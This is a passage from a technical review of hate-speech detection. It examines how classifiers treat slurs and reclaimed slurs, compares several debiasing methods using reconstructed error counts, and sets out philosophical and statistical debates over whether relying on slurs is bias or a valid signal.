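For the Italian and Spanish posts, teams could also use the author's short profile biography. Their results give little sign that this helped, although it should have if reclaimed use depends on who is speaking.

Adding biographies to Crescenzi and colleagues' word-count model made no consistent difference. Macro F1 rose from 0.885 to 0.904 in cross-validation on the training posts, but fell from 0.957 to 0.902 on the validation set and from 0.896 to 0.883 on the official test set. The validation set had only 42 reclaimed posts, so a few errors can move its score by several points.

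Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, modelled each post's author more explicitly. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose language model, read each post and biography and judge whether the author seemed affiliated with the LGBTQ community. They trained one BERT-type model to predict this judgment and combined it with a second that detected reclaimed use. The combination scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary BERT-type model, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ordinary model also received the biographies, so the experiment tests only whether modelling identity separately helps.

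DeepSeek's judgments also suggest why knowing an author's identity wouldn't be enough to recognize reclaimed slurs. The model judged 430 of the 1,086 Italian training posts to be by affiliated authors, but only 207 of the 1,086 were reclaimed. Even if affiliated authors wrote all 207, more than half of their posts would not be reclaimed. LGBTQ people also use these words to quote abuse, discuss the words themselves or criticize one another.

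These results are compatible with Dorn and colleagues' finding that who wrote a text often determines whether it is harmful. Their annotators knew for certain which group the author belonged to, while a biography may show only that someone is an architect in Colombia. When authors do signal their identity in a biography, they often signal it in the post too, so the biography adds little. In one Italian post, for example, the author begins by calling herself disabled and applying a reclaimed slur for gay people to herself.

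More detailed information about a text's author might help more, but Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve hate-speech detection. The same predictions, they argue, would support surveillance of the people the detector is supposed to protect.

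## What happens when the link between word and label is weakened

A platform that doesn't know who wrote a post can still make its detector depend less on particular words. If a word predicts the toxic label only because of how researchers collected the data, weakening the link between word and label should reduce false alarms without causing many more misses. If the word is real evidence of abuse, misses should rise. Most researchers who have tried this weakened the link for identity terms but not for slurs, so there is less evidence about slurs.

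### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless encyclopedia passages to counter false alarms on words such as "gay". For each over-represented term, they added enough passages to lower its toxic share to the dataset average, working separately with comments of different lengths. "Gay" probably accounted for most of the additions. Roughly 370 of the 640 comments containing it were toxic, and lowering that share to the 9.6% average takes about 3,200 harmless passages.

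They measured the effect on template sentences with the *false positive equality difference*, which adds up how far each term's false positive rate lies from the overall rate:

$$\sum_{t}\lvert \text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\rvert$$

The sum for false positives fell from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding random Wikipedia text raised it slightly to 77.7. The sum for false negatives fell from 36.7 to 30.7. On ordinary comments, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.959.

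These sums measure how much the terms differ from one another, not how often the detector is wrong. If the detector missed an extra 10% of toxic sentences for every term, the second sum would stay the same. But the stable AUC suggests that it still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before. We would expect this for identity terms if much of the link came from the dataset.

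### Penalising, removing and masking group words

Developers can also leave the data alone and change the loss. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* describes a penalty on the importance of 25 group words, such as "Muslim", "gay" and "women". The importance of a word $w$ in a text $x$ is

$$\phi(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus w)\big]$$

where $s$ is the raw score for hate minus the raw score for non-hate, and $x\setminus w$ is the text with the word blanked out. The average runs over versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words next to $w$. Training then minimises

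$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the usual loss, $S$ is the list of group words and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty depends on a group word's average effect on the score, so the detector can still use the word together with its context. If "Muslims" raises the score by 2 in hostile contexts and lowers it by 2 in friendly ones, and the two are equally common, the average is zero and there is no penalty. If it raises the score by 2 in every context, the penalty is $4\alpha$.

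The researchers fine-tuned BERT on Gab posts and tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the group words. They assumed that the articles were free of hate speech except in quotations, so every flag on an article counts as a false alarm. The two middle columns below are approximate because they are derived from the average precision and recall over ten training runs.

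| Detector | News articles flagged | Harmless Gab posts flagged | Hateful Gab posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22% | 9% | 33% |
| Group words deleted from all texts | 10% | 9% | 40% |
| Penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 17% | 9% | 31% |
| Penalty, $\alpha=1$ | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Deleting the words halved the false alarms on news but increased the misses, since a detector can hardly recognise an attack on a group when the word for that group is missing. The strong penalty did as well on news without increasing the misses. However, it flagged more harmless Gab posts, probably because it made other words, such as "poisoned", "blamed" and "infection", far more important to the detector. Harmless Gab posts may well contain insults, whereas news articles that mention a group seldom do.

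The gains also did not all replicate when Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Report*. On Gab, the weak penalty again reduced both kinds of error, with flags on news articles falling from 30% to 25% and misses from 42% to 34%. For detectors trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty had cut flags on news from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original study. In the repetition, these flags rose from 8.1% to 9.1%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

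The list of penalised words contains no slurs. The n-word remained the most important word for the Gab detector after the penalty, while "Muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the importance ranking.

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, made this division between slurs and identity terms explicit. They searched posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront for tokens that predict the hateful label, using pointwise mutual information:

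$$\text{PMI}(t,c)=\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

This value is zero if the token $t$ and the label $c$ are independent, and $\log 2$ if they occur together twice as often as chance predicts. Two annotators then sorted the 200 most predictive tokens. They classed slurs, including reclaimed ones, and swear words as "authentic" artefacts, meaning words likely to help identify hate on any platform. They classed identity terms, and stray words such as "country", as "spurious". Ramponi and Tonelli weakened only the links between the spurious tokens and the label.

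Researchers have tried both deleting identity terms spuriously associated with hate from the training posts and replacing them with a single special token. After deletion, the detector learns to associate the neighbouring words with hate instead. After replacement, it can associate the special token with hate, which has little effect on test posts because the token never occurs in them.

Ramponi and Tonelli tested all 16 combinations of training and test platform. Replacement reduced the false positive rate on posts with identity terms in every combination. For a detector trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, replacement cut the rate from 40% to 12%, while deletion cut it to 22%. But replacement also lowered macro F1 in 14 of the 16 combinations, including Twitter to Stormfront, where it fell from 67.7 to 63.1. The paper doesn't report missed hate separately. Since false alarms on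 posts with identity terms went down, the loss must come from more missed hate or more false alarms on other posts.

Even an ordinary group name therefore seems to carry some information about whether a text is hateful. Its link with the label is too strong, but a detector may lose accuracy if training removes the link altogether.

### Weakening the link for slurs

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, also tested slurs. They sorted words associated with toxicity into ordinary identity terms, slurs and other potentially offensive group terms, and swear words that refer to no group. They then trained RoBERTa detectors on the larger of the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had used in their dialect research.

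One of their methods, *debiased training*, started with a simple classifier that only counted words from these lists. They trained RoBERTa jointly with this classifier, so that training pushed RoBERTa less toward learning what the word counts already predicted. After training, they discarded the simple classifier.

Another method kept only the third of the training tweets on which a detector had low confidence in the correct label throughout training. A single word is less likely to reveal the label in these tweets.

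| | Standard detector | Hard tweets only | Debiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all tweets | 94.2% | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged | 10.2% | 6.3% | 11.2% |
| Harmless tweets with slurs flagged | 85.7% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| Harmless tweets with swear words flagged | 64.7% | 62.0% | 44.6% |

Training on hard tweets cut false alarms on identity terms by more than a third without lowering accuracy, but it did not reduce false alarms on slurs. Debiased training reduced false alarms on slurs and swear words but lowered accuracy by nearly four points. We estimate from the published accuracy and F1 scores that, in a test set of 12,893 tweets, it missed about 390 more toxic tweets and produced roughly 95 more false alarms overall, despite producing fewer on tweets with swear words. As with the strong penalty on group words, some of the false alarms seem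 to have shifted to other tweets.

Detectors with debiased training were better than those with standard training at recognizing toxicity in a separate set of sentences, where the toxic ones contain hardly any swear words, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". Every detector still did poorly on this set.

### The trade-off in 553 tweets

The test set contained 553 tweets with slurs or similar group terms. The published false positive rates, including small variations between training runs, imply that annotators labelled only 14 of these tweets as harmless. We can then work out the number of misses from the F1 scores, which were 98.84 for the standard detector and 97.64 after debiased training.

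For the standard detector, 85.7% of 14 is 12 false alarms. If $m$ is the number of toxic tweets missed out of 539, then

$$F_1=\frac{2(539-m)}{2(539-m)+12+m}=0.9884$$

which gives $m\approx 0.6$ (an average over three runs). With 10 false alarms and an F1 of 0.9764, the same formula gives $m\approx 15$.

| | Standard detector | Debiased training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tweets flagged (of 14) | 12 | 10 |
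| Toxic tweets missed (of 539) | about 1 | about 15 |

The same change therefore prevented two false alarms and caused about 15 misses. On these tweets, it would be worthwhile only if a false alarm did at least seven times as much harm as a miss.

Debiased training could easily be worthwhile where more of the posts with slurs are harmless. If the error rates stayed the same and half of 1,000 such posts were harmless, it would prevent about 71 false alarms and add about 14 misses. The two effects balance when 16% of the posts are harmless, but that figure is very uncertain because one of the error rates rests on two tweets out of 14. Still, a platform where people often reclaim or quote slurs would benefit more from weakening the link than this dataset suggests.

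Some of the 15 misses may also be correct classifications. The annotators saw only the text of each tweet, and Sap and colleagues had shown that people who see only the text are more likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. If annotators had labelled a friendly use of the n-word toxic, a detector's correct decision not to flag it would count as a miss.

Zhou and colleagues therefore tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. In one example, it replaced the in-group form of the n-word with "guy". If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This method changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

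A detector trained on the new labels flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, compared with 16.8% for the standard detector and 16.1% for one trained with a debiasing method aimed at dialect. The first detector's F1 on all tweets was 0.7 points lower, but it was measured against the old test labels, some of which are presumably wrong too. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels, though they warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice.

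### Spreading attention across words

All these methods need a list of words or some other way to pick out suspect examples, except for the selection of hard tweets. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, discouraged reliance on any single word. When a layer of BERT mixes information between tokens, *attention weights* determine how much each one contributes. If $a_{ij}$ is the normalised weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the entropy of its attention is

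$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

Entropy is low when one token dominates the mixture and highest when all contribute equally. The new loss rewards high entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_C-\alpha\sum_{\ell}H^{\ell}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the usual classification loss and $H^{\ell}$ is the average entropy in layer $\ell$. The normalisation keeps the differences small. In a ten-token text, a token's entropy can only range from about 2.23 to 2.30.

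In ordinary fine-tuned detectors, the words with the narrowest attention (lowest entropy) were often slurs or insults. In one set of tweets, slurs and insults made up most of the ten lowest-entropy words, and 92% of the tweets containing the n-word were labeled hateful. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that the more strongly a word is tied to one label, the less context BERT uses to represent it. This resembles the idea that a slur cluster works like a list of words, although attention weights are only a rough guide to what affects a detector's decision.

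On 1,000 English tweets labelled for misogyny, the method slightly improved F1. Judging from the scores, false alarms fell from about 200 to 185 of the 540 harmless tweets, while misses rose from about 102 to 107 of the 460 misogynistic ones. The corrected false alarms include non-abusive uses of insults, such as a tweet whose writer jokingly applies a sexist insult to herself "for understanding the basics of life". The paper also reports a 15% fall in the false negative rate, but this probably refers to false alarms, because the paper defines false positives as missed hate, the reverse of the usual meaning.

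The result is less encouraging on another dataset, in which 88% of the training tweets counted as hateful. On the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues, the BPSN AUC, which is sensitive to false alarms about a group, rose from 0.67 to 0.71. Yet the F1 scores imply that the new detector flagged about 93% of harmless sentences, up from about 26%, and caught about 98% of hateful ones, up from about 31%. These four percentages are rough reconstructions from averages over several runs, but they show that a detector can rank sentences better and still produce far more false alarms at the threshold it uses.

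### Adding toxic examples without the words

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, added toxic texts that do not contain the suspect words. This reverses Dixon's remedy, which was to add harmless texts containing those words.

They first looked for concepts that the detector over-uses. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 36,000 Civil Comments posts to predict toxicity ($f$) and trained a copy of it to predict five concepts, such as insult, threat and identity attack ($g$). For each concept, the *concept gradient* is

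$$CG(x)=\frac{\nabla g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla f(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert^2}$$

The concept gradient measures the change in toxicity output per unit change in concept output. If $\nabla g=(0,2)$ and $\nabla f=(0.5,3)$, the concept gradient is 6/4, or 1.5, so a small step that raises the concept output by 0.01 raises the toxicity output by 0.015. Unlike a concept activation vector, which points in the same direction for every text, $\nabla g$ can differ between texts. Garg and colleagues justify this flexibility by noting that RoBERTa predicted the concepts with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a linear classifier.

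For harmless comments, the average gradient for "insult" was −0.12 when the detector was right and −0.04 when it was wrong. If over-reliance on insults caused the false alarms, we might expect a clearly positive value for the wrongly flagged comments. An additional experiment on HateXplain came closest to this, with a gradient for "race" of about 0.2 on harmless posts, but the value was nearly the same whether the detector classified them correctly or not.

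Garg and colleagues next collected the words behind the detector's errors. Their results table lists 71 false alarms and 161 misses on 10,000 test comments. (The text gives 141 misses, but 161 fits the reported accuracy of 97.68%.) They used a language model to pick out the words that seemed responsible for each error and to sort the resulting 786 different words into eight groups. They kept the five most relevant groups and called them *targeted lexicon sets*.

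They scored each set by averaging the absolute concept gradient over all comments containing its words. The first set scored highest for "insult", which they interpret as a sign that the detector relies on this concept too much. But the average includes comments that the detector classified correctly, so a high score doesn't show that the words cause errors. Also, more than two thirds of the errors were toxic comments that the detector missed, so many of the words may come from those comments.

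The retraining experiment used 4,000 comments, half of them toxic, plus 1,000 machine-written toxic sentences that contained no words from the first set. The detector was then tested on 200 comments from a different source.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged (of 104) | 9 | 15 |
| Toxic comments missed (of 96) | 9 | 9 |

False alarms rose and misses stayed the same, although the paper also says the method reduced total errors. F1 fell from 91.0 to 88.0. The test is small, but F1 also fell in cross-validation, from 85.6 to 84.4.

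The one-word detector from the explanation of training helps show why. Its invented dataset has 600 posts with the slur, 470 of them hateful, and 1,400 without it, 420 of them hateful. The table compares the effects of adding 500 posts of each kind.

| Posts added | Score with the slur | Score without the slur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 30% |
| 500 harmless, with the slur | 43% | 30% |
| 500 hateful, without the slur | 78% | 48% |

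The hateful posts reduce the slur's weight from 2.13 to 1.35, but only because the starting score rises by the same amount. Posts with the slur therefore score as high as before, and all other posts score higher. The machine-written sentences may have made this worse, because some are mild criticism, such as "I've seen better work from a kindergartener."

At a threshold of 0.5, adding the harmless posts removes all 130 false alarms in the original dataset, but the detector then misses all 470 hateful posts with the slur. A detector that can use context should do better, provided the added posts resemble the harmless posts it will classify in use.

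Garg and colleagues rejected harmless examples because, they argued, explicitly toxic words inherently contribute to toxicity. They add that the model wouldn't need improving if natural datasets contained harmless sentences with these words. Yet their own test comments include "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team", which the first detector had wrongly flagged. The argument is even weaker for slurs, because researchers have collected many real posts in which people reclaim or quote them. A few harmless examples in the training data also don't guarantee that a detector learns to recognise such uses.

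### Explanations as a training signal

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared the older remedies with penalties based on a wide range of explanation methods, which score each word's contribution to the detector's decision. They studied comments that mention groups defined by race, gender or religion, but excluded comments containing slurs because a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence of toxicity.

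They first asked whether the explanations can identify biased verdicts. For a text $x$ about group $g$, they swapped in each of the other groups $g'$ and measured how far the probability of the original verdict moved:

$$IU(x)=\Big\lvert f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\Big\rvert$$

If the probability is 0.90 for a comment about Black people and 0.75 for the same comment about white people, the *individual unfairness* is 0.15, or 15 points. The best explanation methods were good at identifying unfair verdicts. For a prompted Qwen3 model, the half of the verdicts that depended most on the group word had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Some agreement is expected because both measures capture how the verdict responds to the group word. When the researchers asked the same model whether its verdicts were biased, it labelled only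 86 of 4,000 as biased, and these were less unfair than average.

The explanations were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Measuring unfairness directly on a validation set worked better.

During training, Wang and colleagues penalized the importance the model gave to group words, much like the penalty from 2020. Accuracy held up well, and the clearest gain was a smaller gap between groups in how often the model missed toxicity. But they chose the strength of the penalty separately for each fairness measure, so the improvements don't all come from the same model. As with Dixon's sums, a smaller gap also doesn't mean fewer errors.

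No older remedy improved every measure for every kind of group. For BERT without any remedy, the false positive rates for comments about Black and white people differed by 0.5 points, and the false negative rates differed by 10.0. Balancing the data by group and label raised these gaps to 2.4 and 10.6 points, and spreading attention raised them to 1.0 and 11.7. Both methods reduced the false positive gaps for religion, which were larger to begin with.

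### Editing the representation directly

These retraining studies didn't examine slur clusters, so the clusters may have survived even where false alarms fell. Researchers could instead edit the summary $C$ that the detector uses for its verdict. If $\hat{d}$ is a slur direction scaled to length 1, the edit

$$C'=C-(C\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

removes the part of the summary that lies along it and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a much smaller intervention than subtracting whole cluster averages, as Yu and colleagues did.

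A useful test would count false alarms on quoted and reclaimed slurs, and misses on hostile ones, before and after the edit. If hostile and harmless uses lie equally far along the direction, the edit will lower their scores by a similar amount, and fewer false alarms will again mean more missed abuse. To avoid this, researchers would need a direction that separates hostile from harmless uses of the same slur. They could look for one by comparing hostile and harmless posts that contain the slur.

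## Learned bias or reasonable signal

Two people can agree that a detector relies on slurs and still disagree about whether it should. There are three main views.

On the *shortcut view*, a slur cluster is a sign that the detector reacts to words without judging how the writer uses them. Durrani and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that their detectors rely heavily on lexical triggers. The best argument for it compares detectors with human readers. Anyone fluent in English can tell an insult from a report of an insult, and a detector that scores both alike hasn't learned to do so, even if it does well on a test set made up mostly of insults.

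On the *signal view*, the cluster reflects how people use these words. Slurs predict abuse, and a detector that ignored them would miss a lot of it. Some written policies, such as ShieldGemma's, name slurs. Ramponi and Tonelli, like Wang and colleagues, accept slurs as genuine evidence. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) go further in *xList-Hate*, writing that a slur is often enough for moderators to label a post as hate speech, whatever the context.

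On the *partial-evidence view*, a slur is relevant evidence, but the detector wrongly treats it as sufficient. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested for this error, false global sufficiency, with negative emotion words. They think it very unlikely that any single concept guarantees a label in practice. They also point out that members of marginalised groups often use negative words to describe discrimination against them, so a detector that ignores context may treat the victims as abusers. It may also misclassify someone who quotes a slur that a stranger shouted at them.

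### What a slur does to a sentence

Context can usually cancel a word's effect, so "Steve is not an idiot" doesn't insult Steve. Slurs are different. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* explains, "Ben is not a [slur for Jews]; he is not Jewish" still demeans Jews, because it denies only that the word applies to Ben. According to *The Moral Status of the Reclamation of Slurs* (2021), slurs also stay derogatory in questions, conditionals and sentences with "might", at least when the use isn't reclaimed. Even someone who uses a slur for Italians to declare their love for Italians has said something offensive, despite their kind intentions.

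A detector might therefore give a slur nearly the same weight in "he is a [slur]", "is he a [slur]?" and "he isn't a [slur]". Flagging all three would usually be right, even though the similar weights suggest that the detector ignores context. A slur is harmless mainly in quotation, discussion and reclaimed use, so a fair test of the shortcut view has to use those contexts.

Philosophers disagree about what makes slurs derogatory. Christopher Hom argues that it is their meaning. On his theory, a slur means roughly that members of a group deserve certain mistreatment because of traits that a racist ideology assigns to them. When the group reclaims the word, a new social practice gives it a new meaning. If he is right, hostile and reclaimed uses are like two senses of an ambiguous word, and a good detector would represent them separately.

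Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore deny that slurs have any special derogatory content. On their 2013 *prohibitionist* account, slurs are banned words, and using one offends anyone who cares about the ban. They point out that spelling out the n-word in quotation marks, even to define it, can still offend, which is why people say "the n-word" instead. If the offence comes from breaking a ban, merely mentioning the word can offend too. This theory supports the signal view more than the other philosophical theories do, because it implies that the word's mere occurrence matters.

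The encyclopedia lists several objections. Adam Croom argues that a ban doesn't explain how slurs spread prejudice. Daniel Whiting imagines a society so prejudiced that not even a slur's targets object to it. There would be no ban, but the word could still demean people.

The account also has a limit that matters more for detectors, because it explains offence, which is different from hate speech. "He called me a [slur] on the bus", with the word spelled out, may upset readers, but it attacks nobody. Even if Anderson and Lepore are right, their account supports flagging the sentence as offensive language, but not as hate speech. Conversely, a slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates Black people even if nobody present takes offence.

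Lepore later changed the account. In a 2022 Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture, *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations*, Lepore traces the offence to particular spoken or written forms that trigger negative associations, not to the slur itself. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* (2025), Antony replies that these forms offend because people recognise them as forms of a particular word. Antony's evidence includes mishearing, mispronunciation, and the fact that reclaimed words still offend when people use them as slurs.

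This dispute has a loose parallel in detection. If a slur's written form were responsible for its offence, matching strings of letters would be close to the right method. If the offence depends on recognising the word, a detector should catch a disguised spelling and ignore an innocent homonym, and it needs context to tell the homonym from the slur.

### When a correlation is spurious

Researchers call a link between a word and a label *spurious* when a model shouldn't rely on it, but they disagree about which links qualify. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set the strictest standard. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means that

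$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=0.5$$

for every word $i$, where $x_i$ is 1 if the text contains the word. "Amazing" in a film review fails the test because it predicts praise, although reviewers can also negate it or use it sarcastically.

To model how such links arise, they imagine someone who collects examples from a source where the standard holds. Whenever the word appears with the label 0, this person discards the example with probability $r_i$. Among the remaining examples,

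$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\frac{1}{2-r_i}$$

For a slur whose uses are 90% hateful, $r_i$ would be 0.89, as if someone had thrown away 89% of the harmless uses. Collecting more data in the same way would leave the hateful share at 90%. But the model seems wrong for slurs, because if most people who write a slur are attacking someone, it will look hateful in the data even when no harmless examples have been discarded.

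Their statistical test asks whether the share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ uses of a word is too far from one half to be chance:

$$z=\frac{\hat{p}-0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

A slur that is hateful in 90 of 100 posts gets a $z$ of 8. A common word like "to" would get a $z$ of 4 if 51% of 40,000 posts containing it were hateful. Both count as artefacts under this test, which measures how confident we can be that a link exists, but not whether a sensible reader would use it.

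Gardner and colleagues concede that using the link between "amazing" and praise is helpful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. It becomes a problem when researchers want to know whether a machine understands language. Platforms mostly want accurate classification. The strict standard therefore supports the claim that a detector which relies on slurs doesn't understand hate speech, but it doesn't show that such a detector makes more mistakes.

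Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows why hardly any real text could meet this standard. Suppose positive and negative restaurant reviews are equally common, every review calls the food either delicious or disappointing, and 10% of reviews of each kind contain a negation, such as "wasn't delicious". Then 90% of reviews with "delicious" are positive. That share would fall to 50% only if half of all reviews contained a negation. Nobody would call reviewers biased for writing "delicious" more often than "not delicious". By the same reasoning, a slur will predict hate wherever people use it to attack others more often than they quote or reclaim it.

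Eisenstein prefers to test a word by replacing it. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the label, so the label is *counterfactually invariant* to that replacement. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link between "pizza" and a positive label should be removed, because such links often fail on new data. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would probably still use "amazing" as praise.

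In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" predicted toxicity because of who was writing about gay people and how. A different set of writers could reverse that link, as with "pizza". A slur is more like "amazing", because its link to toxicity comes from its meaning. Eisenstein notes that such links fail only when the meanings themselves change. That is unlikely for "amazing", but reclamation changes what a slur means in one community while it stays an insult in another.

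No statistic computed from the data alone can distinguish a learned bias from a reasonable signal. Eisenstein concludes that researchers need to know about the task, for example that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't change with the identities of the actors.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities from the theory of causation to make the idea of changing a word more precise. Let $x$ mean that a text contains the word and $x'$ that another suitable word replaces it. Let $Y_x$ and $Y_{x'}$ be the labels the text would have in each case.

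$$\text{PN}=P(Y_{x'}\neq y\mid x,\;Y=y)$$

$$\text{PS}=P(Y_{x}=y\mid x',\;Y\neq y)$$

The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the share of texts with both the word and the label that would lose the label if the word were replaced. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the share of texts with neither that would gain the label if the word were added. If adding a slur would make 85 of 100 harmless posts hateful, its PS for "hateful" is 0.85.

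A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it's irrelevant to the sentiment. In natural language inference, by contrast, removing "not" often changes whether two sentences contradict each other, but adding it doesn't guarantee a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues say that even a perfect reader has to rely on such a word. They define a feature's spuriousness as $1-\text{PS}$, where PS is the probability of sufficiency, and admit that this may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any feature.

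The table applies these definitions to hate speech. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Feature | Would replacing it remove a "hateful" label? | Would adding it make a harmless text hateful? |
|---|---|---|
| A slur | Often | Often, but not in quoted or reclaimed uses |
| A mention of some protected group | Often | Rarely |
| The particular group named | Rarely | Rarely |

Replacing the slur in "You are just a [slur] to me" with "friend" makes the sentence harmless, but "All [slur]s should be shot" stays hateful even with a neutral name for the group. A slur is therefore strong evidence of hate speech but neither necessary nor sufficient for it, which fits the partial-evidence view.

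Identity terms need two rows because they indicate both whether a text mentions a protected group and which group it mentions. A detector has good reason to use the first, since changing "I hate immigrants" to "I hate Mondays" removes the hate speech. Unless the rule protects some groups and not others, which group the text names should be irrelevant, because "I hate Muslims" is hate speech too. If a detector scores "I am a gay man" higher than the same sentence about another group, the shortcut view is correct about that detector.

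Flipping accuracy resembles PS, but uses the detector's prediction instead of the true label. Comparing the two would help show whether the detector has learned a bias or is using a reasonable signal. Suppose people judged that adding a slur made 85 of 100 harmless posts hateful. A detector that flagged those 85 would be treating the slur correctly, while one that flagged 99 would be over-relying on it. Without such judgements, the 59% that Durrani and colleagues report for the last layer of BERT could be too high, too low or about right.

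### Why a good detector might also have a slur cluster

To interpret "He called me a [slur]", a detector has to register both the slur and the words "called me", so even a detector that handled quotation perfectly would need to represent the slur internally. Joshi and colleagues tested this idea with a RoBERTa model for natural language inference and two features that predict its labels. The first feature, the overlap in words between the two sentences, is relevant but not sufficient. The second was an irrelevant "!!", which they added to some examples so that 90% of those with the marks had the label "neutral".

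They then rebalanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, and measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from the model's representations. Higher scores mean easier recovery. The score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for word overlap hardly changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. Two other debiasing methods left the "!!" score at 42.9 and 48.5, so the contrast between these changes depends mostly on the rebalancing.

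Erasing word overlap from the representations sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest examples, whereas erasing "!!" did little harm.

If slurs behave like word overlap, a model could keep grouping them together even after training had taught it to use context, so finding them close together in a detector wouldn't favour the shortcut view over the other two. The result also suggests that removing a slur direction from the summary could delete information the detector needs to recognise a quotation, even if it reduces false alarms.

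Tests on unusual sentences can mislead too. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs with high word overlap where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. It got 56% right on a purpose-built set and 94% on a set of ordinary examples. The purpose-built set contained constructions rare in the training data, so the model may have failed because it couldn't process them. HateCheck's quoted and negated sentences could cause the same problem. Flagging them is still an error, but the remedy may be to train the detector on more examples of quotation rather than to reduce the weight on slurs.

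### One rule, two forums

The simplest detector flags every post that contains a certain slur. In an invented example, 1,000 people each write one such post on a forum where 90% of the slur's uses are abusive, and another 1,000 do so on a forum where 40% are.

| | 90% abusive | 40% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts flagged | 900 | 400 |
| People wrongly flagged | 100 | 600 |
| Precision | 90% | 40% |

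The signal view looks right on the first forum but wrong on the second, even though the rule and the word are the same. A detector trained on posts from the first forum would still apply that rule when used on the second.

On both forums, the rule flags everyone who used the slur harmlessly, so its false positive rate on posts containing the slur is 100%, which precision doesn't measure. Defenders of the rule can cite its 90% precision on the first forum while critics cite the false positive rate, and both figures are correct. If most of the harmless uses are reclaimed, the people wrongly flagged are mostly members of the group the slur targets.

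Now compare a detector that uses context imperfectly. It catches 90% of the abusive posts and flags 20% of the harmless ones.

| | 90% abusive | 40% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the word-only rule | 100 | 600 |
| Errors of the context detector | 110 (90 missed, 20 false alarms) | 160 (40 missed, 120 false alarms) |

On the first forum, the detector that reads context makes more mistakes overall than the word-only rule, although it wrongly flags 20 people instead of 100. The two make the same number of mistakes when about 89% of uses are abusive. Above that share, anyone who chooses between them by accuracy alone will pick the word-only rule.

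In Zhou and colleagues' test set, flagging every tweet with a slur or similar term would have been right about 97% of the time. A detector trained on such data gains little accuracy by learning the exceptions, and researchers who test it on such data have little chance to notice that it hasn't learned them.

### The rule being enforced

These calculations assume that everyone agrees which uses are abusive, but the answer depends on the policy. Meta keeps a list of slurs, which it says create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, and removes posts that contain them. It makes an exception for people who use a slur to refer to themselves.

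The think tank AEI describes a case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A drag performer posted a video of a show on Instagram, thanked other users in the caption, and called themselves a "martyr" with a form of the f-slur in front. Meta removed the post because the slur was on its list. AEI presents the removal as an example of the mistakes that still happen with reclaimed words, even under well-intentioned policies. The removal was a mistake under Meta's own rule, which makes an exception for self-reference. The reviewer, whether human or automated, correctly identified the slur but missed the exception.

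Other rules would put the boundary elsewhere. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) broadly interpret the United Nations definition of hate speech, which includes pejorative language about people because of who they are. On their reading, telling a friend not to be "such a [slur for gay men]" is derogatory even if the friend is straight, because the remark perpetuates a stereotype. The same remark is a borderline case under HateCheck's definition, which requires abuse aimed at a protected group or its members.

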